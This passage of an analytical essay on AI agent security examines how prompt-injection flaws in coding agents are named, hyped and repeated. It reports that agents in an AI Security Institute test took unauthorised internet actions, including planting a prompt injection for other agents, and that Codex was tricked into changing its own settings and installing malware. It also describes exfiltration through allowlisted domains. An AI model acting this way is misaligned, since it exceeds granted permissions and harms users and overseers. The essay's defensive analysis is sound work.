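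Public agencies have no product to sell and can reach managers who would never read a researcher's blog. But they rely heavily on other people's work. David C, for example, thanks Rehberger for discussions and borrows a design rule from Willison's conversation on X. The people who write about agent security read and advise each other, so when an agency, a blogger and a start-up agree, their opinions aren't always independent.

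### Names, firsts and August

Many flaws in agents never get a CVE number, so a name like ShadowLeak may be the only convenient way to refer to one. Names also attract press coverage, which can put pressure on a slow vendor.

A new name can make an old method look new. In June 2026 the firm Tenet Security promoted the word "agentjacking" for attacks that trick coding agents into running an attacker's code. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, repeated both the word and the claim that the attacks were new. Tenet's route may have been new, but Rehberger had got several coding agents to run his code the summer before.

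A flaw's name can also make it more frightening by recalling an earlier disaster. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) uses AIR's name for a plugin flaw in four coding agents, Plugin4Shell. The name recalls Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in widely used logging software that attackers exploited around the world. Plugin4Shell was serious, but the attacker first had to control a plugin that the victim used.

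The Cline incident shows how reports can exaggerate the reach of an attack. People downloaded the tampered release about 4,000 times, which does not mean there were 4,000 victims. The start-up grith, which was about to launch a security product for coding agents, titled its account *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The Linux news site LWN (2026) repeated the headline and described 4,000 installations.

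Reporters like to describe a pattern as much as they like to report the first case of something. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) grouped four July findings under a headline that called them the same flaw, and wrote that none was "a lone bug". But her opening example, the forged click in Claude for Chrome, was a missing check that Manifold had proposed to fix with one line of code.

Spain's data protection authority was more restrained in September 2026, when it announced the first breach reported to it by an AI agent acting on its own. The agent belonged to the attacker, so the case differs from those in which an attacker hijacks someone else's agent. Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, cautioning that the account came from the affected organisation and that one notification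 could not establish a trend.

Security conferences affect when findings are published. Bargury's Copilot demonstrations came out in August 2024, Rehberger's month of bugs in August 2025, and the attacks by Zenity, Check Point and Novee in August 2026. Rehberger had reported some of his 2025 bugs to vendors in May and June and had conference talks scheduled for August. He presented several of them again in December at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany, along with his 2024 attack on Claude. Someone who measured the pace of discovery by counting news stories would see a burst every summer and count some flaws more than once.

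### Rehberger's Challenger comparison

Rehberger thinks vendors have grown used to a danger they know about. He takes the idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used "normalization of deviance" to describe how people in an organisation come to accept breaches of a safety rule because nothing bad has followed. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986. Engineers had data showing that seals eroded in the cold, but managers took the success of earlier flights as a sign of safety.

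Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* applies this to agents. It argues that a model's output is unreliable, especially when an attacker may have written part of its input, so other software should check the output before it triggers any action. But vendors increasingly let it trigger actions directly. Because this usually goes well, they relax further and drop human oversight. Temporary shortcuts become normal, and competition pushes everyone in the same direction. Its main evidence is that vendors now sell agents while warning customers that the same agents might compromise their computers.

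In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, his comment on the essay, Willison (2025) shared the concern and wondered whether anybody would care before an attack did real economic harm.

Events in July 2026 suggest that the habit goes beyond vendors. The UK government's AI Security Institute, whose staff study dangerous AI for a living, tested the hacking abilities of models with some of their safety filters turned off. It deliberately gave the agents access to the live internet and put no network sandbox around the test. Willison reports that in 19 cases across 122 attempts, the agents took actions on the internet that the institute had not authorized. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and planted a prompt injection for other coding agents. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm.

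There are good objections to Rehberger's argument. A shuttle accident kills the crew, whereas most agent failures are small enough for companies to learn from. Companies can also accept a risk without ignoring it. In Anthropic's study, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, even though taking people out of the approval step looks like the drift he describes. The argument is also hard to refute, because it is consistent with both a quiet year and a disaster. It is still a sound warning against treating the lack of a known attack as proof of good security.

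### Did the predicted disaster happen?

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (January 2026), Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within the year. The worst version he could imagine was a worm, a prompt injection that would infect a developer's computer and spread to other developers by adding itself to the software packages that the developer publishes. He included himself among the people who run coding agents with almost no restrictions and feel reassured each time nothing goes wrong.

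He also admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that none had happened. Someone who repeats a forecast that often will probably be right eventually, so a correct prediction would be little evidence that he could judge the timing. In August his prediction still stood, and he hoped it was wrong.

No attack of that kind and scale appears to have happened by early December 2026. The Cline incident came closest. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) wrote that from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026 anybody with a GitHub account could have used the flaw to send malware to millions of developers. Cline's own post-mortem left it uncertain whether the prompt injection had led to the theft of the publishing keys. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, concludes that it had, and that the attacker had found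 Khan's public test of the attack before he announced it.

The attacker therefore had most of what Willison's worm would need, and used it to install OpenClaw. The security firm Rescana (2026) found no evidence of data theft or further malware. The damage was small mainly because of what the attacker chose to install.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was much bigger news and arguably a disaster for AI safety testing. But no outsider had hijacked those agents, so it doesn't fulfil a prediction about coding agents and prompt injection.

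A smaller attempt was reported in October. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever Security found a hostile instruction file on a customer's computer. Coding agents look for files with the same name and follow the instructions in them, and a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything. This one was written for OpenAI's Codex, which follows these files only in folders where the user has worked before. It instructed Codex to install a malicious package, but Forever's software blocked the installation.

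In Forever's later tests, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Forever then wrote a different attack for Claude Code. Claude Code was much harder to fool, but it still sent the user's login token to the researchers about half the time. These are Forever's own figures for attacks it had refined, and Forever sells protection for agents. But the original file was on a real customer's machine, and nobody knew how it got there.

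### Do old flaws come back in new products?

The field can also be seen more favourably than Rehberger sees it. Vendors have fixed many flaws within weeks, few victims have come forward, and practitioners had a shared list of risks for agents less than three years after Greshake's paper. Rehberger himself said at the December congress that vendors had fixed many of the flaws he had found in ways that slight rewording could not get around, according to heise online's *39C3*. The best models also resist far more injections than those of 2024 did.

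New products have often repeated mistakes that researchers had already published, which suggests that companies are not learning quickly from each other. Rehberger showed in 2023 that a list of trusted domains is useless if strangers can run programs on one of them, as they could on a Google domain. In August 2025 he found that ChatGPT would load images from a Microsoft cloud domain where anyone can rent storage and read the logs. The list of sites that Codex suggested had a similar flaw. When Google released Antigravity that November, its default list included a site built to record web requests for anyone who sets up a page there.

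Notion, a workplace notes app, released new agents in September 2025. By the next day, Abi Raghuram had shown that hidden text in a PDF could make them send out private data, because the search tool accepted whole web addresses. In May 2026, Willison described a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its own user without approval, and opening an email with outside images could give an attacker links to the user's files. Microsoft had spent months closing an image leak in Copilot the year before. The Codex attack in October repeated another old mistake. Codex first changed its own settings, much as GitHub Copilot had in 2025, and the change applied to every later session on the computer.

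These cases don't show how common flaws are, because researchers look for flaws they already know how to find and don't write reports about secure products. Rehberger's 2025 project is better evidence, since he found flaws in every coding agent he reviewed. Willison noticed the same few patterns throughout the first half of the project. Counting attacks wouldn't show how common flaws are either. Cross told eWeek that the number of SQL injection vulnerabilities fell in the first half of 2009, even as attacks rose sharply.

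The favourable view fits how companies train models and repair reported flaws, but Rehberger's fits how they launch products. Developers can stop an agent from loading a stranger's image or editing its own permissions without solving prompt injection. For SQL injection, CISA and the FBI recommend building the safe method into the libraries that developers use, so that one person's mistake can't expose millions of people, but teams that build agents often still have to remember each precaution themselves.
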